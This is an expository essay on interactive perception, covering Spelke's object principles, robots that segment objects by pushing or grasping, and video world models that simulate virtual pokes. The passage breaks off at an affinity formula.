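# Interactive perception and objects as independently manipulable units

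## What it means to pick out objects by acting on them

In interactive perception, an agent makes forceful contact with the world to produce informative signals, and uses its knowledge of the action to interpret them. The term comes from robotics. A robot often has to handle things it has no stored model of, and a camera image may not show where one thing stops and the next begins. The robot can get more evidence about these boundaries by pushing something and recording what moves with it. This suggests defining an object as a part of the world that something can move as a unit, independently of the rest. Psychologists who study infants and computer scientists who study video and causal structure have reached versions of the same definition in other ways.

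A photograph of two wooden blocks of the same colour, lying flush against each other on a table, could just as well show one long block with a groove across the middle. If the groove and the gap look alike, a sharper photograph will not help, and a view from the other side of the table may not either. Someone could test this by pushing the left half straight back, at right angles to the row. If the left half slides and the right half stays where it is, there are two blocks. If the whole thing swings round, there is either one block or two glued together, which would move in the same way.

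The direction of the push matters, because pushing the left block towards the right one would drive both across the table whether or not they were joined. Two rigid parts that move relative to each other are separate, but co-movement, in which two parts of a scene undergo the same motion when something is pushed, pulled or lifted, shows only that this particular action did not separate them. The strength of the action matters too. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016), the standard survey of the robotics work, gives the example of two Lego blocks, one pressed onto the other, that behave as one rigid body under a weak pull but come apart under a stronger one.

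A program can count objects by comparing camera frames from before and after a push. It first estimates optical flow, the motion of each image point between frames, which one can picture as an arrow at each point. In the block scene, the arrows on the left half might be twelve pixels long and those on the right half close to zero. The program then groups points whose arrows fit a single rigid motion. This gives a segmentation, a division of the image or scene into regions, ideally one for each object. The arrows within a region can differ, because when a block turns, points far from the pivot travel further than those close to it. If the camera moves, the whole image flows, even when nothing on the table has moved relative to anything else.

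A partition is a segmentation whose regions, or cells, do not overlap and together cover the scene. "Left block, right block, table" is one partition of the photograph and "both blocks, table" is another. The first refines the second because each of its cells lies inside a cell of the second. If a push separates the blocks, the finer partition replaces the coarser one.

Pushing objects at a chosen place gives stronger evidence of how they are connected than watching them move. If the two blocks sit on a sliding tray, they move together because the tray carries both, so their shared motion is little evidence of a joint between them. An intervention is a change someone makes to one part of a causal system while the other parts keep working as before. Pushing the left block with a finger comes close to this, because it adds one force in one place without changing the friction, weight or glue.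 If the right block then moves too, something connects it to the left one. The possible interventions depend on the agent's action set, which is all the actions it can carry out, including those its tools allow.

### Counting, following and naming

The push settled a question of individuation, which is where one object ends and another begins, and so how many there are. Following an object over time and saying what kind of thing it is are different tasks. The three are easy to confuse because people usually do them all at once.

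*Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) describes a display that shows how following an object differs from finding its boundary. An object passes behind one screen, and after a pause an object comes out from behind a second screen some distance away. Adults judge that there are two objects if nothing crosses the gap between the screens, but only one if something does. They have to decide whether the object they see now is the one they saw before, even though its boundary is never in doubt. They decide this by whether a connected path could join the two appearances.

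Naming an object requires knowing what kind of thing it is. But one can count the implements in a drawer of unfamiliar dental tools without being able to name any of them, which suggests that people can pick out objects before they can name them. Spelke cites the philosophers David Hume and David Wiggins for the opposing view that people can perceive the unity and boundaries only of particular kinds of objects, not of objects in general. On that view, a viewer finds the edges of a horse by fitting a model of a horse to the scene. Spelke argues instead that a general process first divides the scene into bodies, which the viewer then recognizes. I think the better argument for this order is that a learner must already have picked out a horse to find out what horses are like.

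One argument that picking out objects comes before learning what they are like is that a learner must already have picked out a horse to find out what horses are like.

A horse and its rider are a hard case for Spelke because they touch and move together, so watching them gallop, for however long, doesn't reveal the boundary between them. Spelke accepts that the general process for perceiving objects cannot find this boundary. In Spelke's account, the process still rules out any object made of the horse's leg and the ground, or of the rider's head and a tree behind it, which leaves fewer candidates for recognition to try. A person could also find the boundary by pulling the rider off, without knowing what a horse is.

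### Spelke's four principles

Spelke drew four principles from experiments on young infants, and they apply to surfaces in three-dimensional space. Two points that are adjacent in the view count as connected if they are also adjacent in depth and stay adjacent as they move.

Under the cohesion principle, two points lie on the same object only if a path of connected points links them. Under the boundedness principle, two points lie on distinct objects only if no such path links them, so any two linked points lie on the same object. Together, the principles imply that two points lie on the same object if and only if a path links them. Being linked by a path is an equivalence relation, so the principles partition the visible surfaces into maximal connected patches.

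Oddly, the two blocks are one object by this criterion while they lie still, because a connected path runs from one to the other, and two objects after the push. Spelke accepts that the still blocks are one object, and infants' responses to touching, stationary objects fit this. But the number of objects then depends on what happened to move while somebody was watching, and Spelke concedes that a full theory would have to specify the interval of observation.

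The other two principles, rigidity and no action at a distance, help most where something hides part of the scene. Under rigidity, a perceiver interprets objects as moving rigidly if possible. Two surfaces with different rigid motions therefore count as two bodies, unless a flexible part between them is visible. Under no action at a distance, a perceiver interprets separated objects as moving independently if possible. When the two ends of a rod move together on either side of a screen, the perceiver therefore takes them to be connected behind it. Spelke (1994) later regrouped the principles as cohesion, continuity and contact, with boundedness included in cohesion.

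Later work in machine vision uses the term "Spelke object" for a group of physical parts that reliably moves as one when forces act on it. The 1990 principles concern motion that a viewer sees, but this definition also covers how the parts would move under pushes that nobody has made yet.

### What contact adds

Bohg and colleagues define interactive perception as any approach that uses forceful interaction to make perception simpler or better. A forceful interaction is any action that exerts a force on the environment, such as pushing a cup, shaking a tray, or sliding a finger along a surface to feel its material. Moving a camera does not qualify and belongs instead to the older field of active perception, which the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy introduced in 1988.

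The survey claims that contact has the benefit of creating signals that would not otherwise exist, and that knowing the action has the further benefit of making those signals easier to interpret. A robot can get the first benefit without the second. If it watches a person push a ball on a table, the motion immediately distinguishes the ball from the table, but the ball's weight stays uncertain because the robot does not know how hard the person pushed. If the robot pushes the ball itself, it knows the force and can work out the weight.

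In a simple case, a sharp push gives a block of mass m an impulse J, and the block slides to rest on a table with friction coefficient μ. It travels a distance d = J²/(2μgm²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so m = J/√(2μgd). Someone who knows μ and sees d must also know J to tell a heavy block pushed hard from a light block pushed gently.

For counting, it need not matter who moves the objects. Bohg and colleagues note that a robot can count the Lego blocks correctly after seeing a person lift the top one. If the robot acts itself, it can also choose the most informative action and feel how the blocks were attached.

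Contact is also risky. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey of how robots gather visual evidence, recommends it only where moving the camera cannot safely provide the needed information, since a push may damage an object or change the scene irreversibly. Small pushes reduce the risk. The robot in *RISeg* (2024) moved its gripper only two centimetres at a time among objects that often touched.

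In their survey, Bohg and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson to show the value of handling objects. They report that people asked to find a reference object among irregular solids were right 49% of the time from a single image, 72% when they saw the objects rotate, and 99% when they could touch and turn them.

The figures are doubtful. The survey cites Gibson's *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966), which describes the same solids but a different test. People felt one solid behind a curtain and judged whether a second had the same shape. Beginners made errors, but after an hour or more of training an adult could complete a run without any. Gibson's account of the test gives no percentages and does not compare still views with rotating ones.

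The 49% score in the experiment Gibson published in 1962 is for touch. Norman, Phillips and colleagues recount in *Perceiving Object Shape from Specular Highlight Deformation, Boundary Contour Deformation, and Active Haptic Manipulation* (2016) that people in the experiment identified cookie cutters correctly 95% of the time when they could explore them with their fingers, and 49% when the experimenter pressed the cutter into the palm. O'Dell and Hoyert give the same numbers in *Active and Passive Touch* (2002). They add that the original study had several flaws, though later studies with better controls also favoured active touch.

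Norman and colleagues had 30 adults match the shapes of plastic bell peppers. Scores were 93.5% higher, in relative terms, when the pepper rotated on a screen or when people could turn it in their hands than when it stayed still. The gain was about the same for sight and touch. Motion clearly helps people recognise a shape, but this experiment gives no evidence that the motion has to come from their own hands. None of these studies tested individuation, because every participant received one object that was already separate.

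### A jar, a plate and a shelf

One scene serves as an example from here on. A jar with its lid screwed on stands on a table, next to a plate with a napkin on it. A shelf is bolted to the wall behind the table and does not touch the table.

Someone who identifies objects by name will list a table, a jar, a lid, a plate, a napkin, a shelf and a wall. If we ignore the floor, cohesion and boundedness pick out only two objects while nothing moves, because everything on the table is connected to the table and the shelf is connected to the wall.

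Lifting things changes which of them count as separate objects. Lifting the jar also lifts its lid, so by this test they are one object. Lifting the plate also lifts the napkin, but the napkin can be lifted without the plate, so they are two objects. The shelf doesn't move when tugged, so it counts as part of the wall.

An agent that can only lift and tug would count a jar and its lid as one object, and a shelf and the wall it is fixed to as another. An agent that can also twist can remove the lid, and a person with a wrench can take the shelf off the wall. The room starts out the same for all of them, which raises the question of whether the number of objects in it depends on who is acting.

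## How robots separate objects by pushing and grasping

A robot facing the jar and the plate would first record colour and depth with a camera, and a program would estimate a segmentation from the image. The robot then chooses where to touch and which way to push, pushes, and takes another image. The program measures how each part of the scene moved, groups the parts that moved together, and corrects the segmentation. The robot keeps pushing and the program keeps correcting until no doubtful regions remain or the robot reaches its limit on pushes.

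*Bootstrapping Robotic Ecological Perception from a Limited Set of Hypotheses* (Le Goff, Mukhtar and colleagues, 2018) compares 15 earlier methods of segmenting objects by interaction, most of which follow this loop. Some methods cut the image into patches smaller than any object, then merge the patches that move together. Others start with candidates for whole objects, which the robot confirms or rejects by pushing. Merging can't find a boundary that runs through the middle of a patch, so the patches have to be small, which leaves many to test.

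Of the 15 methods, 11 assume that the objects stand on a table or similar flat surface, and 14 assume that they are rigid. With a flat surface, a program can fit a plane to the depth readings, delete every point close to it, and treat the remaining points as belonging to objects. This separates the jar from the table before the robot touches anything, so the robot only has to use pushes to determine how the remaining points divide into separate objects.

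### Two early robots

In 1988 Tsikos and Bajcsy had a robot arm take apart a heap of objects by pushing, picking and shaking. Bohg and colleagues describe the aim as making the scene simpler for the vision system, which had to sort the heap into sets of similar shapes. The arm only had to spread the objects out until an ordinary camera image was easy to segment, a process roboticists now call singulation. It did not need to test any particular guess about where one object ended.

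In 2003, Fitzpatrick and Metta described a humanoid robot that pushed a single object on a table and used optical flow in its camera images to separate the moving region from the still background. The robot's arm was also moving, so the robot had to learn to recognise it. Otherwise, the hand and the object would have formed one region. Bohg and colleagues point out that the robot's program did not use knowledge of the robot's own movement to interpret the flow.

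### Why the choice of push matters

Suppose a program has found two touching patches and gives a probability of 0.5 to the guess that they are one object. The robot pushes one patch at a slant towards the other, and both move together. If they are one object, the program expects to see this 95% of the time, the remaining 5% being tracking errors. If they are two, it still expects to see it 40% of the time, because one can shove or drag the other along. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of one object:

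0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.70

The robot then pushes at right angles to the line between the patches. Two separate objects would move together only 10% of the time under this push, while a single object would still do so 95% of the time. The patches move together again:

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.96

Both pushes had the same visible result, but the better-aimed one was much stronger evidence. It multiplied the odds in favour of one object by 9.5, compared with about 2.4 for the slanting push. A second slanting push would have raised the probability only to 0.85, and the robot would have needed four in all to get past 0.96. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the pushes as independent tests. If one block dragged the other along because of a rough edge, it will probably do so again when the robot repeats the push.

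The robot has to choose a push before it knows the result, so it needs the average value of each push over the possible results. One measure of this value is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of the program's uncertainty. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is one bit. On average, the slanting push would remove 0.28 bits and the push at right angles 0.62. Seeing the patches separate after either push would be strong evidence of two objects. The slanting push is worse mainly because it often fails to separate two objects.

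In *Probabilistic Segmentation and Targeted Exploration of Objects in Cluttered Environments* (2014), Van Hoof, Kroemer and Peters describe a robot whose program starts with many small patches, estimates how likely they are to belong together, and chooses pushes that should reduce the uncertainty. Bohg and colleagues class its choices as greedy, meaning that it looks for the best next push without planning later ones. Pajarinen, Lundell and Kyrki instead plan several actions ahead in *POMDP Manipulation Planning under Object Composition Uncertainty* (2020). This takes more computation, but it can help when a push that gives little evidence by itself makes a more informative push possible.

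### Keeping several guesses at once

A real scene has more than two patches, and the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of patches. Five patches can form objects in 52 ways, and ten patches in 115,975. In *Embodied Uncertainty-Aware Object Segmentation*, Fang, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2024) keep this manageable by treating each pile separately, because the state of a stack of blocks at one end of the table rarely affects how things at the other end should be grouped.

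Their program first looks for the piles that need attention. It uses the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation network trained on 11 million images. Given any point in the picture, the network returns a mask, which is the set of pixels it assigns to one thing. The program queries the network at many random points. If the masks in a region match, it accepts that region as one object. If they differ, it builds several complete guesses about how the region divides into objects and keeps them all.

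To choose a push, the program simulates a copy of the scene for each likely guess. Two neighbouring parts might be one solid in one copy and two solids in another. The program tries a set of random pushes in every copy, predicts the resulting depth images, and selects the push whose predicted images differ most between copies. A push along the line between two parts scores badly because the predicted images are nearly the same.

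After the real push, the program tracks each supposed object and looks for a single rigid motion that carries its old points onto its new ones. The fraction of points that fit gives the object a wholeness score s. Each guess h about a region then gets the score

S(h) = (average s of its objects) − λ × (its number of objects − the fewest in any guess)

where λ sets the size of the penalty for extra objects. The penalty is needed because splitting a rigid thing into pieces never makes the fit worse: each half of a block moves as rigidly as the whole.

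If every push moves the jar and its lid together, "one object" and "jar plus lid" fit equally well, and the penalty makes the program choose one object. That agrees with the definition Fang and colleagues use, under which pieces of matter are one object if they always move together rigidly. But after three gentle pushes, the program can also count a cup and the saucer it sits in as one object, even though a person could lift the cup straight out. The program can make this mistake because the robot has seen only three motions, while the definition covers every motion the pieces could undergo.

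The researchers tested the system on 20 real scenes using 74 different objects, with three pushes in each scene. They scored it with an F-score, which combines precision (how much of a mask belongs to the object) and recall (how much of the object the mask covers), averaged over objects. Chosen pushes raised the score by 8.3 points, from 78.2 to 86.5, and random pushes raised it by 3.5 points, from 78.5 to 82.0. Each gain has a standard error of 2.4 points. Choosing the pushes appears to work better, but 20 scenes are too few to be confident about how much better.

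When the program discarded the earlier images and segmented the scene afresh after each random push, its score did not improve, going from 79.5 to 79.1. The gain from random pushes therefore came from using the record of how things had moved, since disturbing the scene did not by itself make it easier to segment.

### Grouping points by a shared motion

When an object turns, points on it move at different velocities, so a program that groups points by their motion has to account for rotation. *RISeg* does this with the spatial twist, a quantity from rigid-body mechanics.

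Let p be the position of a point, measured from a fixed origin such as the camera, and let ṗ be its velocity. Let ω be the angular velocity of the object. The program computes

v = ṗ − ω × p

For any other point q on the same rigid object, q̇ = ṗ + ω × (q − p). Subtracting ω × q from both sides gives q̇ − ω × q = ṗ − ω × p, so the two points have the same v. The twist, which is the pair (ω, v), is therefore the same for every point on the object and every set of axes attached to it, provided that the origin stays the same.

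Suppose a plate turns at one radian per second about a pivot 10 cm from the origin. On the line from the origin through the pivot, a point 12 cm from the origin moves at 2 cm per second, and a point at 15 cm moves at 5 cm per second. Subtracting the rotation rate times each point's distance from the origin gives 2 − 12 = −10 and 5 − 15 = −10 cm per second. Both results equal the velocity the plate would have at the origin if it reached that far.

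A single point gives no angular velocity, so the program defines a small set of axes from three nearby pixels that are not in a line. It tracks these axes from the image before the push to the image after it, using optical flow and depth, and computes their twist. It repeats this for many triplets scattered over the objects. Noise makes the twists on one object differ slightly, so the program uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether each pair of triplets lies on the same body. It then groups the triplets and spreads each group's label to neighbouring pixels that move similarly.

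The robot in *RISeg* uses MSMFormer, a neural network that segments unfamiliar objects in still images, to help choose where to push. The network also outputs a confidence score for each pixel. The program looks for two high-confidence regions less than 10 cm apart with a low-confidence region near the line between them, and the robot pushes one of the two at right angles to that line. This is the better-aimed push of the worked example. However, if the network merges two objects with high confidence and marks nothing near them as low-confidence, the program won't choose a push there, even though one could correct the mistake.

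To test *RISeg*, the researchers built 23 tabletop scenes, each with four to six toy foods of similar shapes and colours. The robot made two or three pushes per scene. An object counted as correctly segmented if its mask had an F-score of at least 75%. Before any push, fewer than 20% of the objects met this standard. After the last push, *RISeg* had correctly segmented 80.7% of the objects, while MSMFormer correctly segmented 52.5% from a still image of the same final arrangement.

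The still-image network also improved a lot, because the pushes had moved some objects apart. Fang and colleagues saw no such improvement when they segmented each new image from scratch. They used a different segmenter and, in that comparison, pushed at random, whereas *RISeg* aimed its pushes at uncertain boundaries. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. The 28-point gap at the end is the fairest measure of what motion tracking adds in *RISeg*, since both methods benefited from the rearranged scene.

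### Doing without a learned segmenter

*rt-RISeg* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the segmentation network from the method. Its program marks everything above the table plane as unlabelled material, divides it into rough clusters, and plans to push one cluster by 2 cm. Before pushing, it shifts the cluster by that distance in the image and checks for overlap with other material. If the overlap exceeds 30% of the cluster's area, the program rejects the push, because the neighbour would probably move in the same way and the two would look like one object.

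The program also works while the robot is moving. The camera is mounted on the robot's wrist, so the whole image shifts during a push. The program uses the robot's joint angles to calculate the optical flow caused by the camera's own motion, then subtracts it. The remaining flow comes from motion in the world, which the program groups by twist. A neural network estimates the optical flow, but no part of the method is trained on what objects look like.

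In 20 scenes with three to five pushes each, the program segmented 75.1% of the objects correctly by the same 75% standard. MSMFormer and the Segment Anything Model scored between 45% and 50% on the final arrangements. MSMFormer tended to merge neighbouring objects, while the Segment Anything Model tended to split them. Because the program starts with no labels, it was well behind both networks after one push, but it overtook them after two or three. Its score can't be compared directly with the 80.7% for *RISeg*, because the scenes and objects were different.

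Qian and colleagues note that their program produced a mask for about 90% of the objects, so many of the failures were masks with ragged edges. When they gave these masks to the Segment Anything Model as prompts, the boundary score rose from 51.8 to 74.9, while the overall overlap score rose only from 75.4 to 79.5. I take this as good evidence that motion and appearance supply different information. The pushes were enough to find most of the objects, and the trained network traced their outlines better.

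### Things that stay put or bend

A program that labels only what moves can't label a cast-iron pot that is too heavy for the robot to move. The loop in *rt-RISeg* ends when everything above the table has a label or no valid push remains, so the robot would keep pushing an immovable pot until it ran out of valid pushes. Two heavy pots side by side would both have a twist of zero, which gives no evidence about whether they are one object or two.

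Le Goff and colleagues' robot also learns from touches that move nothing. It touches a place, checks whether anything moved, and trains a classifier to predict which other regions it could move. This produces a map of movable and non-movable areas without assuming that objects are rigid or rest on a table. The map does not show how many objects there are, because one movable area may be an object, several objects, or part of one. A later section covers what this implies for things that nobody present can move.

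If a robot pushes one corner of a cloth napkin, that corner slides and wrinkles while the rest lies still. Because the napkin doesn't move as a rigid whole, a program that expects rigid motion will tend to split it into fragments or fail to accept it as a single object. Fang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that everything in the scene is rigid.

Objects with joints are easier, because each part is rigid and the joint allows only certain motions. In *ArtReg* (2025), the robot pushes objects to detect hinges, and grasps and pulls them to detect sliding joints such as a drawer's. After each action, the program revises its estimate of how many objects are present and how their parts are connected. It can then treat a pair of scissors as two linked parts, whereas a test that assumes every object is rigid would find two unrelated objects.

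### Turning pushes into training labels

A robot would be slow if it had to push everything before it could recognise anything. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020) point out in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* that the result of an interaction can serve as a label for training a system that uses vision alone. The robot pushes objects while collecting training data, and afterwards it can segment new scenes from a single image.

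In *Self-Supervised Unseen Object Instance Segmentation via Long-Term Robot Interaction*, Lu, Khargonkar and colleagues (2023) used a mobile robot to separate sets of five toy foods that had been packed together. The robot pushed the toys about 20 times per scene, taking a picture before and after each push. By the end, most of the toys were usually separated. The program could then recover the correct masks even for the first picture, where all the toys were touching.

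MSMFormer first gives a rough segmentation of every picture. The program then works backwards from the last picture, matching each mask to one in the picture before and using optical flow to predict where it should have been. A mask that covers one toy keeps matching, while a mask that covers two usually matches badly once a push has separated them. For each object, the program selects a mask that changed little after a push, and a video-tracking network uses it to find the object in all the earlier and later pictures.

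The researchers retrained MSMFormer on 321 of these pictures, mixed with the synthetic images from its original training, and tested it on 107 others from the same setting. The share of correctly segmented objects rose from 61.6% to 92.2% for the version that uses only colour, and from 80.7% to 88.0% for the version that also uses depth. Mixing in the synthetic images was important. In one trial that used only the robot's pictures and kept part of the network fixed, the F-score on a separate public set of cluttered scenes fell from 88.5 to 51.0 because the network had fitted too closely to a few toys.

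They then had the robot clear a table of unfamiliar objects. It succeeded in 17 of 40 grasps with the original network and 32 of 40 with the retrained one. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. If the first image was segmented wrongly, the researchers stopped the trial to protect the gripper and counted all five objects as failures, which happened twice with the original network. The original network did better in two of the eight layouts, with ten successful grasps out of ten against the retrained network's seven. Retraining helped most where objects were crowded together, which is where the original network tended to fail.

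Pairs of objects that stay together when pushed cause more harm here than in a single scene. Lu and colleagues note that methods relying on one push label two objects as one if both move together. Their own method makes this less likely by using long sequences of pushes, but a jar and its lid would stay together through 20 pushes as easily as through one. The program would select their combined mask because it stayed consistent, and that mask would train the network to treat a jar with a lid as one object, which would be wrong if the lid had only been resting on the jar. The toys in this experiment did not fasten to each other, so the results don't measure how often this would happen in a kitchen.

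The robot also chooses its pushes using the network that needs correcting. It picks one of MSMFormer's masks at random and pushes the object that mask seems to cover. A bad mask still sends the arm to roughly the right place, and even a poorly aimed push into a pile of toys may separate them. If the network misses an object entirely, that object moves only if something else bumps into it.

### Lifting things away

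Grasping separates an object from its surroundings more cleanly than pushing does. A pushed object stays among its neighbours and rubs against them, whereas lifting breaks its contact with whatever it was merely resting on or touching. If the robot then takes the object out of view, the program can compare images from before and after. The changed pixels show where the object was, but they also include shadows and any neighbour the gripper knocked. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work that collected training masks this way, one object per grasp.

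Lifting is a limited test of whether objects are separate, because gravity keeps anything resting on the lifted object moving with it, as when a napkin rises with the plate beneath it. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) uses the same example to show what a table-clearing robot must know, and tries to obtain that knowledge by simulating pushes in a video model.

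When a robot holds an object, the gripper moves with it, so the program still has to separate the two. In *Robot-Supervised Learning for Object Segmentation*, Florence, Corso and Griffin (2019) trained a network to recognise the gripper. The robot photographed its empty gripper in many positions, and the program used the gripper's location, calculated from the joint angles, and the depth image to cut it out of the background. The network was trained on these cut-outs. When the robot later held an object, the program cut out the gripper and object together, then removed the part that the network recognised as the gripper, leaving the object.

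The test used 30 household objects, with 20 pictures of each. The measure was intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover together. The average was 0.64, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. Bowls and mugs scored above 0.9. Scores were low for small objects mostly hidden by the fingers, such as a golf ball (0.29) and dice (0.22).

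The test included cloth, which the pushing methods can't handle well. A T-shirt scored 0.83 and a tablecloth 0.41, while the earlier method scored almost zero on both. The program looks for whatever is in the foreground with the hand and doesn't check whether its points moved rigidly, so it can find a hanging shirt however much the shirt folds. None of these experiments included liquids. A gripper can't pick up a puddle, and lifting a glass of water lifts the water too, so the robot would have to pour the water out to learn that it can be separated from the glass.

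A robot must know roughly where an object ends before it can grasp it. Florence and colleagues avoided this requirement by starting with the objects already in the gripper. In the table-clearing test by Lu and colleagues, the original network segmented two layouts so poorly that the robot found no workable grasp for any object. Pushing largely avoids this problem because it requires only a place to make contact, so it makes sense for a robot to push first and grasp once the objects have separated.

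### Cluttered shelves in 2026

Recent robots often act to see better, and rely on a trained network to locate the objects. *Learning Object-Centric Spatial Reasoning for Sequential Manipulation in Cluttered Environments* (2026) presents Unveiler, a system that retrieves a target from a pile by removing the objects in its way. A segmentation network produces the masks at every step, and in clutter the number of masks may differ from the number of objects. Unveiler removes one object, takes a new picture and segments again, so the errors tend to decrease as the pile shrinks. Tsikos and Bajcsy's arm simplified its heap for much the same reason.

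In *Learning Decomposed Visibility for Efficient Active Exploration of Cluttered Scenes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a robot that explores a cluttered shelf by deciding at each step whether to move its camera or push something. It divides the shelf into small cubes of space and estimates how much each option would change what it can see. If the camera has seen a cube in a fraction φ of K views, one more view raises that fraction by (1 − φ)/(K + 1) if the cube is visible and lowers it by φ/(K + 1) if it is not. If the chance of seeing the cube is also φ, the expected size of the change is 2φ(1 − φ)/(K + 1). This is small for cubes that the camera nearly always or nearly never sees, and it shrinks as views accumulate. A network predicts the change that a push would cause. The robot adds up the changes over all the cubes for each option and takes the option with the larger total.

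Some objects on a crowded shelf are hidden from every position the camera can reach, and the robot can expose them only through contact. On ten real shelves, with 20 actions each, the robot found 79.2% of the objects that were hidden at the start, against 54.2% for a version that could only move the camera. Results varied widely between shelves, with standard deviations of 23 and 35 points. Over all objects, hidden or not, the share that the robot missed fell from 45.7% to 29.1%.

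These pushes do not test where one object ends and the next begins. The robot's map gives each cube a category, such as mug, and the program does not check which cubes move together. The network learned the value of a push in simulation, where the researchers could try every candidate push from the same starting arrangement. A physical robot can't do that, because each push changes the scene for the next one.

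## Finding movable objects with simulated pushes in video models

With a model trained to predict video, a program can simulate a robot's push using only a photograph. The program gives the model a photograph of a jar and a plate on a table, adds a small made-up motion, called a virtual poke, at one point on the jar, and has the model predict how everything else in the picture would move. If the predicted motion covers the jar and its lid but stops at the table, the program marks the jar and lid as one object.

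Such a model learns from ordinary videos without object labels. It can predict the videos well only if it has learned which parts of a scene tend to move together. A group at Stanford University built three systems on this idea: Counterfactual World Models in 2023, SpelkeNet in July 2025, and the Probabilistic Structure Integrator (PSI), whose main paper appeared in June 2026.

### Moving a patch of the picture

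Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, trained a network on pairs of video frames about a quarter of a second apart. The network received the whole first frame but only 1% of the patches of the second, and had to fill in the rest. Most things in a scene shift only a little in that time, so copying pieces of the first frame to new places nearly reproduces the second, and the few visible patches show where the pieces went.

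This makes the network's predictions easy to control. To simulate a push on the jar, the program copies a small patch of it and pastes the patch slightly to the right in an otherwise blank second frame. The network fills in the rest as if the frame came from a real video in which that part of the jar had moved. The program then computes the optical flow between the photograph and the predicted frame, and counts all the moving points as part of the jar.

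A shifted patch could also mean that the camera turned, in which case the whole scene should shift. Bear and colleagues therefore trained a version of the network that also took the camera's movement as input. When they set this input to no movement, the predicted motion nearly always stayed on objects.

They had more trouble with objects that touch. If one book lies on another, a shift in a patch on the top book could mean that it is sliding alone or that both books are moving together. To resolve this, they added patches that stay still. If a patch on the top book moves while one on the bottom book stays still, the only sensible prediction is that the top book slides alone.

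The network also predicted a single outcome where several were possible. When a patch on someone's hand moves, either the hand is waving or the whole person is walking. A network trained to minimise its average error in pixel colour blends the two and produces a blurred body that has half moved. The flow program estimates motion poorly from this blur, and the outline often spreads onto neighbouring objects.

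### Sampling motions instead of averaging them

*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) addressed the blur with SpelkeNet, which assigns a probability to each possible motion at each place. Many complete motions can be sampled from these probabilities, so that the hand waves in one sample and the person walks in another, instead of every sample being a blend of the two.

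SpelkeNet also represents the poke as a flow vector instead of a pasted patch. The vector specifies only how far and in what direction a certain point moves. A pasted patch keeps the lighting from its old position and may not look the way that part of the object would after a real movement. SpelkeNet predicts flow as well, so the program no longer has to estimate it from a generated picture. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the first report on PSI, adds that using flow helps keep an object's shadow out of its outline, because models that work only with pictures tend to move the shadow along with the object.

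PSI handles colour, flow and camera motion in one network with seven billion parameters, trained on three million video clips. It can therefore predict how a scene would move and then draw what it would look like afterwards, which SpelkeNet could not do alone. For finding objects, it is much the same as SpelkeNet, and the main scores reported for the two are identical to two decimal places. The 2026 paper mostly adds new uses, such as finding the parts of jointed objects.

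An ablation, a test that removes one feature at a time, gives a rough idea of what each change contributed. Scores measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines (intersection over union), averaged over objects. Counterfactual World Models scored 0.481, a version of PSI that still used pasted patches scored 0.576, and the full PSI scored 0.681. The move to flow therefore seems to account for about half the gain. The rest could come from differences between PSI and the 2023 network in size, training videos and sampling.

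The score of 0.481 comes from the paper's main table and matches the score that Venkatesh and colleagues report. The ablation table lists 0.334 for the same model. This is probably a copying error, because the main table gives 0.334 as the score for a different system.

### From a poke to an outline

The program has to choose where to poke, since a poke on a bare wall is no use. For each place p in the photograph, the model gives a probability to every flow token. A flow token is a code for one kind of small motion, or for none. The program adds up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for appreciable motion:

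P_motion(p) = Σ Pr(f | x, c = 0, p), summed over all f in F

Here x is the photograph, c = 0 specifies that the camera is still, f is a flow token, and F is the set of tokens whose motion exceeds a chosen size. If the model gives a patch of the jar an 80% chance of staying still and divides the other 20% among various motions, P_motion is 0.2 there, while on the wall it might be 0.01. The program pokes only where P_motion is above a threshold.

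A poke is a flow token at one place, again with c = 0. The tokens are arbitrary codes, so the researchers worked out which motion each token stands for by averaging all the real flow vectors that the encoder turns into it.

The model then fills in the flow for the rest of the picture, one location at a time in random order. At each location it samples a token from the current probabilities and adds it to its input, so each sample affects the later ones. Once it has sampled motion for a forearm, motion in the upper arm becomes more likely. If it sampled all the locations at once, each sample would be independent of the others, and the predicted flow could show the forearm moving without the rest of the arm.

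The program repeats this for several pokes in different directions at the same point. For every point u in the picture it computes

D(u) = (1/N) Σ v_j · f_j(u), summed over j = 1 to N

where N is the number of pokes, v_j is the vector of poke j, and f_j(u) is the flow that the model drew at u in response. The dot product is positive if u moved the same way as the poke and negative if it moved the opposite way. It is zero if u stayed still or moved at right angles.

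Suppose the program pokes the jar right, left, up and down by one unit each. The lid follows every time, so its four products are all 1 and D is 1. The shelf never moves, so its D is 0. A cat in the background walks to the right in all four samples, so its products are 1, −1, 0 and 0, which average to 0. The directions have to vary so that motion unrelated to the poke cancels out.

The formula works less well when objects rotate. If a poke at one end of a long spoon rotates it about its middle, the far end moves the opposite way and gets a negative score, although it belongs to the same spoon. The spatial twist in *RISeg* avoids this error because it accounts for rotation. Averaged dot products will outline the whole spoon only if it slides in most of the samples.

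Finally, the program uses Otsu's method to choose a cut-off for D that splits the points into two groups. The method tries every cut-off and keeps the one that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. Points above the cut-off form the object. Otsu's method will find two groups in almost any picture, even if the poke landed on something that can't move, so a badly chosen poke can produce a clear outline that doesn't match any object.

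### Finding every object in the picture

Given a starting point, the program finds one object. To find all of them, it pokes many places where P_motion is high and records the flow at every point after each poke. The flows recorded at a point u form a list φ(u). With N places, R directions and T samples of each, the list has 2NRT numbers, because each flow vector has a horizontal and a vertical part. Fifty places, eight directions and three samples would give 2,400 numbers for every point.

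The affinity of two points is the dot product of their lists:

A(u, v) = φ(u) · φ(v)

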